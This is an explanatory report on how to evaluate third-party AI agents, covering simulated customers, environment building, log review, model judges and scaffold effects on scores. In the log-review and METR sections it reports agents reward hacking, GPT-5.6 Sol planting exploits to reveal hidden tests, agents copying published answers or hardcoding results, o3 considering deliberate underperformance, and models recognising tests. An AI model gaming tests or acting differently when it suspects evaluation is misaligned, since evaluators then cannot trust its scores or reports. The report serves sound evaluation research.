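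The model could also read the tool's code in these tests, which it usually can't. With only documentation, it would probably do worse, and in a long conversation each error could affect later replies. An evaluator who wants to use a model anyway should let ordinary code keep the data and have the model write only free text, such as the note a warehouse worker leaves about a damaged parcel. But an evaluator who has enough information to write that code might as well use it for the whole tool.

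### Customers played by a model

The refund agent's environment also includes its customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in as many as 77.8% of those with simulated customers. The simulated customers were easier to serve because they volunteered details at once and rarely got annoyed. About 29% of the turns people wrote were short, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer.

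Making a simulator more realistic is difficult. A prompt based on findings about real customers brought some of the simulator's habits closer to those of people, but lowered the overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. This was a small trial, so a better prompt may still exist.

The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same GPT-4o agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent passed 67.0% of τ-bench's shop tasks when the customer was Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two evaluators could therefore report scores nine points apart for the same agent without either making a mistake.

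Seshadri's team also recruited people from four countries. Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that one standard simulated customer would not reveal. They also report that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. This finding is weaker than it looks because they labelled tasks as hardest when the agent failed all five simulated runs, so its score started at zero and could only stay the same or rise on a second measurement.

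For comparing agents, the Sim2Real study recommends running most tests with a simulator and having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank in the same order with people as with the simulator, the simulator is probably good enough for ranking them. A team testing only one agent should instead check whether the agent's success rate with people is close to its rate with the simulator.

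### How often automatic construction works

Building all this by hand takes days, so researchers have tried to get models to do it. Most of the measured attempts are on software projects, where the model has to install the right packages and produce a container that runs the project. Published success rates vary widely.

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 334 problems from 40 projects in nine programming languages, and its best result was 37.7%. But *EvoConfig* (2026), using the older GPT-4o, built working environments for 88.1% of 420 Python projects, compared with 22.1% for a plain GPT-4o prompt. *EnvAgent* (2026) produced containers that ran for 66.7 to 90.7% of 54 scientific projects, depending on the model, while the systems it was compared with reached 37.0 to 51.9%.

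The gap is probably mainly due to how each study defined success. Fu's team also required the builder to write a test that failed before a known fix and passed after it. *EvoConfig* and *EnvAgent* report whether the environment built or ran, which is only part of what an evaluation needs. Programming language also matters. In *Multi-Docker-Eval*, Go projects did best, at 54.5%, while C, C++, Java and Rust projects did worse because they often depend on system libraries that are hard to guess.

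Builders also overestimate their own work. With Claude Sonnet 4, the better of the two building systems in *Multi-Docker-Eval* submitted results for 47.4% of the problems but passed on only 35.5%, so a quarter of its submissions were unusable. For the other system, the averages across models were 22.4% and 8.9%, so about three in five submissions were unusable. In the better system's failed submissions, the container was rarely at fault. More often, the generated test passed before the software was fixed, which is the fault that *FACET*'s second condition detects.

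None of these studies built a shop with a refund tool, but *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 1,000 invented apps for shopping, travel, finance and other purposes. For each app, a model writes ten tasks, then a database to support them, sample data, about 35 tools and the code for checking results. The system runs what the model wrote and returns any errors for it to fix, up to five times. Generating the database, sample data and tool code each succeeded in 87 to 88% of cases, and 100 environments cost about $57 in model fees.

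The 57-cent environments are built for training and don't have to match anybody's real tools, so an evaluator may not be able to build one for every agent at that price. The team also allowed up to 10% errors at each stage to save money. That might be acceptable when an agent learns from thousands of environments and a few are faulty, but an evaluator with one environment per agent has no others to offset its faults. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* reports that combining automation with human review produced its best tasks, and the review probably accounts for most of the cost.

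### What a broken environment does to the score

*EnvAgent* and its competitors score zero when the container they build doesn't run. This is fair because the study is testing the builders. In a test of the refund agent, the same rule would penalize the agent for the evaluator's mistake.

Suppose an agent can solve 75% of the tasks in its job. The evaluator writes 40 tasks, but eight are broken. The agent passes 24 of the other 32, so it scores 60% if the broken tasks count as failures. A second, equally good agent whose 40 tasks all work scores 75%. With a shared environment, both agents would at least have faced the same eight broken tasks.

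Leaving out the broken tasks brings the first agent back to 75% in this example, but only because the missing tasks were no harder than the rest. In practice, the tools that are hardest to imitate may also be the hardest to use. If the evaluator couldn't build the split payments or the partial refunds, the score on the remaining tasks overstates how well the agent performs. The evaluator should report how many tasks were dropped and which tools they involved.

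The graders in *Agent World Model* can return "Environment Error" as a separate verdict. This helps with visible faults such as timeouts, but a wrong answer in a normal-looking tool response is harder to catch. Such a fault can also make the agent look better than it is. If the imitated refund tool rejects late returns with a helpful message and the real one refunds them without checking, an agent that never checks the return date will still appear careful in the test.

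OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats broken problems, such as those with missing files or unreliable tools, as common enough that evaluators should routinely check for them. An evaluator who builds a new environment for an agent could start by reading every failed trajectory and a sample of the successful ones.

### When one shared environment costs less

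Let F be the cost of building a shared environment, a the cost of fitting one agent to it, and b the cost of building a separate environment for one agent. For n agents, the shared approach costs F + an and the separate approach costs bn. If b is greater than a, the shared environment becomes cheaper when

$$n > \frac{F}{b-a}.$$

With invented figures of 30 person-days for F, 1 for a and 4 for b, the two approaches take the same amount of work at 10 agents. If automation cuts b to 1.5 person-days, they break even at 60. In either case, a firm that tests five refund agents a year should build separate environments, and the operator of a public leaderboard with hundreds of entries should use a general harness.

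The result is very sensitive to b, which depends in turn on how often automation works. Say an automatic attempt takes half a day, including a person's check, and every failure means building by hand for four days. If a share s of attempts succeeds, the average cost is

$$b = 0.5 + 4(1-s).$$

A success rate of 75% gives the 1.5 days above. At 38%, close to the best result in *Multi-Docker-Eval*, b is almost 3 days and the break-even point falls to about 15 agents. At 88%, b is slightly less than a, so the shared environment never saves time. Nobody knows which rate applies to refund agents. These calculations also assume that the half-day check catches every failure.

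The formula also assumes that adapting each agent to the shared environment takes about a day. This is plausible for coding agents, but the refund agent might need new tools, a new policy and changes to its prompts. If that takes four days, a equals b and the shared environment never saves time, however many agents there are.

The model omits maintenance. If the shared environment needs 10 person-days of maintenance a year and each separate one needs 1, the first-year break-even point at b = 1.5 falls from 60 agents to about 27. Retesting new versions of an agent could shift it again. If a new version has the same tools, the evaluator can reuse either kind of environment with little work, but if the tools change, someone has to update the separate environment or the adapter to the shared one.

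It also leaves out validity, that is, whether the test measures what the evaluator wants to know. Comparing costs only makes sense if both tests do. A shared shop may be much cheaper and still give little evidence of how an agent handles this company's store credit, while a separate environment can be cheap because it is a poor imitation.

### Comparing agents that took different tests

Per-agent environments use different tasks by design, so their scores are hard to compare. If one shop's refund agent passes 80% of its own tasks and another shop's agent passes 70% of different ones, the first agent may be better, or its tasks may be easier. OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed to support a claim that one system outperforms another.

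This matters a lot to a shop choosing between two vendors, but not to someone who only wants to know whether one agent is ready for use, or whether version 6 is better than version 5. A good solution is for the shop to build one environment around its own orders and policy and ask both vendors to connect their agents to it, which they would have to do anyway before a sale. Both agents then take the same test, and the test still resembles the job.

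A public comparison has no single buyer to build an environment around. The usual suggestion is to give every agent a shared core of tasks as well as its own. If the two refund agents above do equally well on the core, the second shop's own tasks are probably harder.

The core has to be large for this to work. With 20 core tasks, one trial each and success rates around 70%, two equally good agents can score up to 28 percentage points apart by chance (a 95% range that treats all the results as independent). Reducing that to 10 points requires about 160 tasks. Comparing the agents task by task would narrow the range somewhat, but an evaluator who needs 100 or more core tasks has nearly built a shared benchmark.

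It is also difficult to write tasks that mean the same thing in every environment, because shops have different return policies. If the core imposes its own policy, the agents no longer run with the instructions their owners wrote. The evaluator can choose cases that almost every shop would treat alike, such as a return requested two days after delivery or a refund for somebody else's order. But most agents will pass the easy ones, so those do little to separate good agents from bad ones. Even in cases that shops treat alike, one agent may need a single call to issue a refund while another needs four.

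The evaluator can also run a simple reference agent of its own in every environment. If that agent passes 80% of the tasks in one shop and 50% in the other, the second test is probably harder. This method requires no common tasks, but the reference agent may suit one set of tools better than the other. Combining it with a small core of common tasks would give two imperfect estimates of difficulty, and if they disagreed, the evaluator would know not to publish a ranking.

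Neither remedy helps with agents that do different jobs. A refund agent and a coding agent have no sensible shared core, and ranking them in a single table wouldn't mean much.

### Whether the agent recognises an artificial setting

An agent that recognises a test may be more careful than usual. It might ask every simulated customer for confirmation but skip this with real ones. A separate environment for each agent could reduce this problem because the agent sees its familiar tools, but people often build these environments quickly, and small oversights let the agent recognise the test.

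*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes several such oversights in a simulated habitat where agents look after a crew. All the equipment readings started at zero because nothing had run yet, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Agents also noticed placeholder names. The researchers ran the simulated equipment for 24 hours before each test and made the clock advance a little with each tool call. In 672 later episodes, only three reports contained "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated", and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of them. The researchers acknowledge that agents could have suspected the habitat wasn't real without writing it.

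A shop needs the same treatment. Its database should contain months of old orders, including some that are abandoned or badly typed, and no customer should be named Test User. Time is easy to get wrong. *Trilemma* (2026) reports that agents that treated their environment as simulated mostly did so because they noticed the clock moving forward with each tool call, which the habitat's designers had added for realism. A clock that also runs between calls probably looks more natural.

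*Trilemma* classifies these agents separately from those that suspect an evaluation. The distinction matters because companies run agents in staging systems for ordinary reasons, so an agent that notices an artificial clock may not have concluded that someone is grading it.

When a model simulates an agent's tools, the replies may reveal that the tools aren't real. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses another model to detect such replies. The detector reads a coding agent's conversation and scores each tool result from 0 (certainly simulated) to 1 (certainly real). It is told that about half are real. An evaluator could run a similar detector on a simulated refund tool and fix the replies that score low, but the agent might still recognize replies that the detector misses.

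Recognising a test doesn't always change the result. OpenAI's playbook describes a study in which the research organisation Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might cause its developers to remove abilities or block its release. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples without that threat. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. This is reassuring about deliberate underperformance in this test, but it is little evidence of whether a refund agent follows its policy more strictly when it suspects a test.

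To check whether clues that the shop is fake change the agent's behaviour, the evaluator could run the same refund tasks in two versions of the shop, one with the obvious clues removed and one with a few put back, such as placeholder names and an empty order history. If the agent skips confirmation more often in the first version, its scores in the second are too high. If it behaves the same in both, it may be ignoring the clues, or it may have recognised both shops as fake.

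## Recording and scoring what an unfamiliar agent does

Once the agent is connected and its environment works, the evaluator has to decide which of three levels of evidence to record from each run: the agent's final answer, the changed state of the environment, or the full trajectory. In τ-bench's refund task, these are the message telling Mei that her return is on its way, the order marked "return requested", and everything the agent read, wrote and did during the run.

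An outsider can nearly always get the agent's answer, and whoever controls the environment can inspect its state. But whoever runs the scaffold, often the vendor, holds most of the trajectory.

### What an outsider can see of the four agents

| | Final answer | Changed state | Trajectory | Failures that may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding agent in a terminal** | Yes | Yes, the whole container | Mostly, from the agent's logs and a relay for its model calls | Intentions that appear only in reasoning the model's provider withholds |
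| **Hosted browsing agent** | Yes | Only on websites the evaluator runs | Only what the product displays | Mistakes on other sites, such as typing an address into the wrong form |
| **Company's refund agent** | Yes | Yes, if its tools write to a test database | The conversation, and calls to any substitute tools | Whether it applied the policy or guessed correctly |
| **Personal assistant** | Yes | The test mailbox and calendar, but its memory only if it runs locally | Mostly, if it runs locally | Private emails it read without needing to |

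An evaluator who controls the environment can reconstruct part of a missing trajectory. Suppose the refund agent calls a substitute payment service, which logs the time and inputs of every call. If the log has a refund at 10:04:12 and the customer wrote "yes" at 10:04:40, the agent issued the refund before it had permission. The evaluator can tell this without seeing the shop's code. The web server behind a test shop similarly logs the pages a browsing agent requests.

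These logs contain only what reaches the environment. They don't show that an agent misread a price, or that it considered and rejected a worse action. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 thought about deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly. In another, o3 looked for a solution that had leaked into a task's metadata and didn't find it. The final answer and the environment would have looked the same if o3 had done neither.

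### Graders that expect one particular route

A developer who has watched one agent solve a task can easily mistake its route for the only correct one. Suppose a grader for refunds requires the agent to find the customer, look up the order, read the returns policy and issue the refund, in that sequence. An agent that has the policy in its prompt would fail because it never calls a policy tool. An agent with a single tool that finds the customer and the order together would also fail. Even an agent with the expected tools could make the three lookups in six different sequences, and the grader would accept only one of them.

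With an unfamiliar agent, the grader should require only what every acceptable run has in common. Here, that means a refund of the right amount, the customer's consent before any change to the data, and no other changes. A state check can verify most of this for any agent whose changes the evaluator can inspect.

State checks and answer keys can also be too narrow, and Kirgis and colleagues collected several examples. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too small a range of numbers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In τ-bench's airline tasks, a type error caused the grader to reject correct cancellations. An unfamiliar agent is more likely to trigger such faults because it may write numbers or name files in a way the grader's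 author never tried. Testing the grader on correct solutions from several agents would catch some of these faults.

Evaluators often score coding agents with hidden tests, which the agent hasn't seen and which are run after it changes the project. These tests don't restrict how the agent fixes the fault, but they cover only what they were written to check. According to a METR study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests, often because the code was hard to read or broke the project's conventions.

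The tests also have to stay hidden from the agent. METR (2026) reports that during its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. If the evaluator adds the tests to the container only after the agent stops, the agent can't read them there. If the agent can submit several attempts, the evaluator also has to limit how much each result reveals.

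Some requirements are hard to check with a program, such as whether the refund agent explained a refusal clearly. A language model or a person can judge this from the conversation, whichever tools the agent used. Human review is slow, since reading 400 trajectories at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, and a long coding run may need more than 15 minutes. For the refund agent, it makes sense to have a program check the database, a model look for problems in the conversation, and a person read the runs the model flags and a random sample of the rest.

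### How often model judges agree with people

Kirgis and colleagues compared model judges with people on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether an agent failed through its own error or because of a fault in the benchmark, such as expected actions that broke the airline's written policy. For each failed run, they received the full transcript, the policy, the answer key and a five-step procedure for reaching a verdict. The researchers compared the verdicts with their own manual review, which found 25 faulty tasks. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same tasks by hand.

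| Reviewer | Tasks flagged as faulty | Share of flags that were correct (precision) | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found (recall) | Agreement with the manual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% | 72% |

The agreement figures look better than they are because a reviewer who flagged tasks at random would agree with the reference half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

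$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, here 0.5. Kappa is 0.64 for Amazon's team, 0.60 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.44 for GPT-5. So Sonnet agreed with the reference almost as well as a second group of people did, while GPT-5 was clearly worse. With only 50 tasks, none of these figures is precise.

The comparison may also overstate the models' accuracy. The researchers already had the models' verdicts when they checked the tasks by hand, and those verdicts could have influenced their own, which served as the reference. Amazon's team had no such influence on the reference.

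Using two judges and keeping only the flags they agree on doesn't help much. The two models flagged 29 of the same tasks, but only 23 of GPT-5's flags were correct, so at least six of the shared flags were false alarms.

False alarms become a much bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. If a share $\pi$ of runs contains it, and the judge has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other runs, then

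$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, so its false-alarm rate $f$ is 0.48. Suppose it had the same error rates when checking 1,000 runs for refunds issued without consent, and 50 runs contained one. It would flag 46 of those 50 and raise 456 false alarms, so a person would have to read about half of the runs to find the real cases. A judge with a narrower question would probably do better, but the evaluator should measure this on a sample that people have labelled.

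How much a false alarm matters depends on the purpose of the review. Kirgis and colleagues point out that someone looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, can check every flag by hand and should worry more about missed cases. Someone estimating how often agents cheat needs to control both kinds of error. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also recommends deciding the purpose first. Its example uses logs from 40 Cybench challenges to check whether the evaluation itself worked.

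Model judges may be weaker where people have no clear criterion to give them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task in METR's November 2026 capability update. The article is a second-hand summary and gives no figures.

### What HAL's transcripts revealed

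*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) reports the largest of these log reviews, which covered 1,634 transcripts from 36 combinations of model and scaffold on three benchmarks: AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and SciCode, which asks agents to program scientific algorithms. The team used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for behaviour the user describes.

In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the benchmark's published answer on Hugging Face or in a paper instead of doing the research. The benchmark would score this as successful web research, although customers' questions don't have published answer keys. Eight cases among 1,634 transcripts would hardly change an overall average, but two or three could noticeably raise one agent's score on a small test. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

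Scores can also make an agent look worse than it is. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one barrier in the environment or scaffold, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a software package it couldn't load. An evaluator who saw only the scores would blame the agent for all of these failures.

A barrier that occurs in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run, including the successful ones, contained at least one failed tool call, so agents often recover from errors. To estimate a barrier's effect, the evaluator should compare success rates with and without it. For example, if an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and barriers occur in 24 of the 60 failures and 12 of the 40 successes, it succeeds in 33% of runs with a barrier and 44% of runs without one. That difference is much smaller than the presence of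 barriers in 40% of failures suggests, and some of it may arise because harder tasks have more barriers.

AssistantBench and one scaffold give agents conflicting instructions for reporting a missing answer, which makes the score misleading in a different way. An evaluator who saw only the score would think a model had made something up when it had correctly explained that it had no answer. AssistantBench also tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had enough information. An evaluator could easily mistake this caution for poor research. Such conflicts seem especially likely with third-party agents, since they come with instructions that the benchmark's author has never read.

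The most serious problem was in a scaffold from τ-bench's official repository. It gives the model a few worked examples, some of which were actual tasks from the benchmark. Anyone comparing scores could have mistaken the effect of this leak for skill at customer service. The HAL team noticed the problem only after paying for the runs, and excluded the scaffold from its results. An outside evaluator can't inspect a closed agent's prompt for leaked examples, so writing new tasks is the best protection.

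Two failures can also differ greatly in the harm they would cause. A web agent scores zero whether it gives no answer or leaks a customer's credit card number. In HAL's logs, some agents booked flights with the wrong card. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar difference using 13 τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy.

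The HAL team checked its automated review by reading a sample of the flagged transcripts. This measures false alarms but not missed cases, so more than eight agents may have found published answers.

### When METR discounted successes gained by cheating

Reading trajectories can substantially change a headline result. METR initially estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or grader to get credit. The pass and fail results alone would not have revealed this. Counting only the successes without reward hacking reduced the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations.

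METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR reviews and scores agent runs. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. Language models, a keyword search and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from a task's length. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

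The result is sensitive to rescoring because few of the tasks are very long. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. If the reviewers reject a few successes on the longest tasks, the crossing point can move by hours.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so an agent may cheat more or less in a vendor's scaffold than in METR's.

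An evaluator of an ordinary coding agent faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent passes 30 of 50 tasks but cheats on eight of those 30. Its score is 60% if the eight count as successes, 44% if they count as failures and 52% if they are left out. Counting them as failures is a reasonable default, though the agent might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. The evaluator can find out by closing the loopholes and running the eight tasks again. Until then, the evaluator should publish both the 60% and the 44%, and explain which runs it rejected and why.

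### A common format for trajectories

A model judge or human reviewer can work faster if trajectories from different agents have the same layout. Kirgis and colleagues divide a complete log into inputs, execution and outputs. For the refund agent, the inputs are its instructions, the policy, the tool descriptions and the starting data. The execution is every message, tool call, result and error, plus the model's reasoning if available. The outputs include the final reply, the reason the run stopped, the grader's decision, and the information the grader used to reach it.

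Tools for analysing logs, such as Docent, Inspect Scout and Apollo's Revealer, don't all use the same format. Kirgis and colleagues see some value in this variety, because agreeing on a format too early could entrench a poor one. But they want logs to be interchangeable between tools, which would also save evaluators from writing a converter for each combination of agent and tool.

If an agent has several sub-agents working in parallel, a useful log format has to record which of them received each piece of information, as well as the messages themselves. Otherwise a reviewer may blame the sub-agent that issued a refund for ignoring a warning that only another one had seen. The format should also distinguish events that didn't happen from events that the owner removed from the log. If a trajectory has no policy lookup, the refund agent may have skipped it, or the shop may have removed it because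 the policy is confidential. A model judge might report a violation in either case.

No log format can supply information that the vendor doesn't release. If a hosted browsing agent returned only a final message, its log would be almost empty even if it followed a standard format.

### The case for log access and the reasons to refuse it

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis is necessary but not sufficient for credible evaluation. People use a score to infer that an agent has an ability, that the ability will be useful in real work, and that the agent will use it safely. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and a pass or fail result doesn't show which ones are.

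Their main evidence comes from the 25 faulty tasks in τ-bench's airline half. Nine had expected actions that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which means the agents averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The increase is this large partly because the researchers began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, but they did identify a specific fault in each of the 25.

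A careful reader could have found the nine contradictions by comparing the answer key with the policy, so the example doesn't quite prove that logs are necessary. Logs are harder to replace for finding the ambiguous instructions, because some of these appeared only when the simulated customer misunderstood its role, for instance by confusing the direction of a flight.

Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections to log analysis. They argue that better benchmarks would not be enough because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find, and METR's experience supports this. They also argue that outcomes are not enough, because a test has to predict future behaviour and a success that depended on a loophole may not happen again. Critics point out that model judges have flaws too and that long logs are expensive to read. The researchers think recognising a specific behaviour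 is easier than carrying out the whole task, and that reading a few logs is more informative than paying for more runs. That seems right for finding faults, but their own comparison produced false alarms, so people still have to check the judges' verdicts. Some of the researchers work for organisations that make log analysis tools, including Transluce, which makes Docent.

Kirgis and colleagues name contamination, trade secrets and privacy as reasons for owners to withhold logs. They propose redacting the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

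Privacy is the easiest concern to deal with in a test, because the refund agent can serve invented customers, so that its logs contain no real person's purchases or card number. Privacy is a much stronger concern with logs from live use. Removing names from them may not be enough, because a complaint about an unusual order can identify the customer.

Trade secrets are harder to protect by redaction because a reviewer may need the parts that would be removed. The logs may reveal the agent's prompts, the design of its tools and how it divides up the work, which a competitor could copy. But to decide whether an agent cheated, for example, the reviewer has to know what its instructions allowed. Controlled access is better because the evaluator can read the instructions without publishing them.

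The risk of contamination is a reason to restrict who can read the logs, even when they contain no secrets. A published trajectory can include the solution to a task, and another agent might later find that solution online or learn it in training. This risk doesn't justify withholding the logs from the evaluator who wrote the task.

Controlled access to very sensitive logs already works in some cases. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have been able to use reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI again had to approve the published summary. A small firm testing a shop's refund agent might not get the same terms, and an outsider who gets access might not be able to publish everything it finds.

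A vendor that won't hand over all its logs could let the evaluator choose a random sample after the test and read those logs in full on the vendor's premises. If 10% of the runs contain a problem, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. The vendor would have to save every log before learning which runs the evaluator will choose, so that it can't alter the sample. The evaluator could then compare the sampled logs with its own record of the agent's calls to the test environment.

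## How the choice of harness changes the score

If a coding agent passes 62% of its tasks, that score depends on the model, scaffold, environment and budget, even when the evaluator has good logs and a sound grader. The environment includes the machine, and changing its memory limit alone moved Terminal-Bench scores by 6 points. The budget is the limit on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), time or money at which the evaluation harness stops the agent.

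In symbols, the score is a function of these four things,

$$\text{score} = f(m, h, e, b),$$

for model $m$, scaffold $h$, environment $e$ and budget $b$. To measure what the scaffold contributes, a researcher has to change $h$ and hold the other three fixed. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares scaffolds on medical tasks, keeps the tasks, the model version and the time limit the same and runs each scaffold as released.

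Published results often name the model but not the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) criticizes this practice, citing Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. The model solved 45.9% of the problems in a standardized scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference is larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as progress between models.

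### How a ranking can reverse

If a scaffold helped every model equally, the evaluator could use any scaffold and still rank the models correctly. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gives an example where it didn't. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants, which have to search the web, read files and run code. The table has the scores of two models on the harder questions:

| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater |
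|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 55.8% | 83.7% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview** | 69.4% | 75.2% |

ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. In the other scaffold, the model plays three roles: a planner breaks up the task, an actor carries it out, and a rater decides whether the answer is good enough. Switching from ReAct to this scaffold adds 28 points to Opus's score and 6 to Gemini's, which turns a 14-point lead for Gemini into an 8-point lead for Opus.

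The reversal depends on how the evaluator treats technical faults. The table leaves out attempts in which Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's own software library couldn't read. If those attempts count as failures, Opus scores 69.8% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and Gemini leads in both columns. Even with them left out, the two models' 95% intervals overlap in each column. The example illustrates how a ranking can reverse, but it doesn't prove that these two models really change places.

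Other studies disagree about how common reversals are. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on banking conduct rules, a task close to the refund agent's. One small Qwen model ranked first of the four, at 93.6% compliance, when a reviewer step checked its work, and last, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the policy. Here too, the intervals of neighbouring models overlap. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on long AI research tasks, ranked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in the same order in all three of its scaffold settings. Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds, in which the order of agents stayed stable even though their scores became hard to predict.

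Reversals are probably most common between models of similar ability. On GAIA, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Starace's five models, came last with every scaffold at both levels of difficulty. A large lead with one scaffold is therefore decent evidence that a model is better, but a lead of a few points may disappear with a different scaffold.

### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

Starace's study is one of the more carefully controlled studies. He registered his predictions in advance, then tested each of five models in each of three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each question. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. In the third scaffold, a planner without tools writes a complete plan, and an executor then follows it.

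The main result is the 28-point difference for Opus. On the same harder questions, with technical faults counted as failures, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Haiku. These gaps somewhat overstate the effect, because the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds would still differ by chance. For GPT-5.5, no direct comparison between two scaffolds shows a clear difference.

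Starace acknowledges another weakness in the comparisons with ReAct. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so Opus's 28 points reflect both the tools and the control loop. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them gives the study's most convincing result. On the harder questions, Haiku scored 20 points higher with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with the planner and executor. The other three models showed no clear difference. Using either scaffold for every model would therefore put Haiku or Gemini at a disadvantage.

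Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions once he removed the faulty attempts, with gaps between scaffolds of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Starace switched off the models' reasoning to control costs. A model that plans in its own reasoning might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use, with reasoning on.

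### Specialised and general scaffolds on HAL

Using one general scaffold is convenient for comparing many models, but specialised scaffolds usually did better in the two benchmarks where *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) compared them. HAL's general scaffold has the same tools and prompts for every benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests reproducing papers, the specialised CORE-Agent did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of software faults, SWE-Agent did better in 11 of 12. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

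If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, a specialised scaffold would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time, and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time. The evidence from SWE-bench is therefore much stronger. But both results concern only one general scaffold, and a better one might have closed the gap.

This is roughly what happened on CORE-Bench Hard. In late 2025, the HAL team published results for Claude Opus 4.5. A week later, as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* recounts, the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported a much higher score using Claude Code. HAL's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* list these results for the same model:

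| Scaffold | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| HAL's general scaffold | 33.3% | $127 |
| CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
| Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |

Claude Code is a general coding agent that wasn't built to reproduce papers, so specialisation can't explain its lead. It also cost less than a third as much per solved task as either of the others. The HAL team checked Carlini's result, corrected some grading errors by hand and declared the benchmark solved. In the first results, Opus 4.5 had appeared to fail at most of these tasks.

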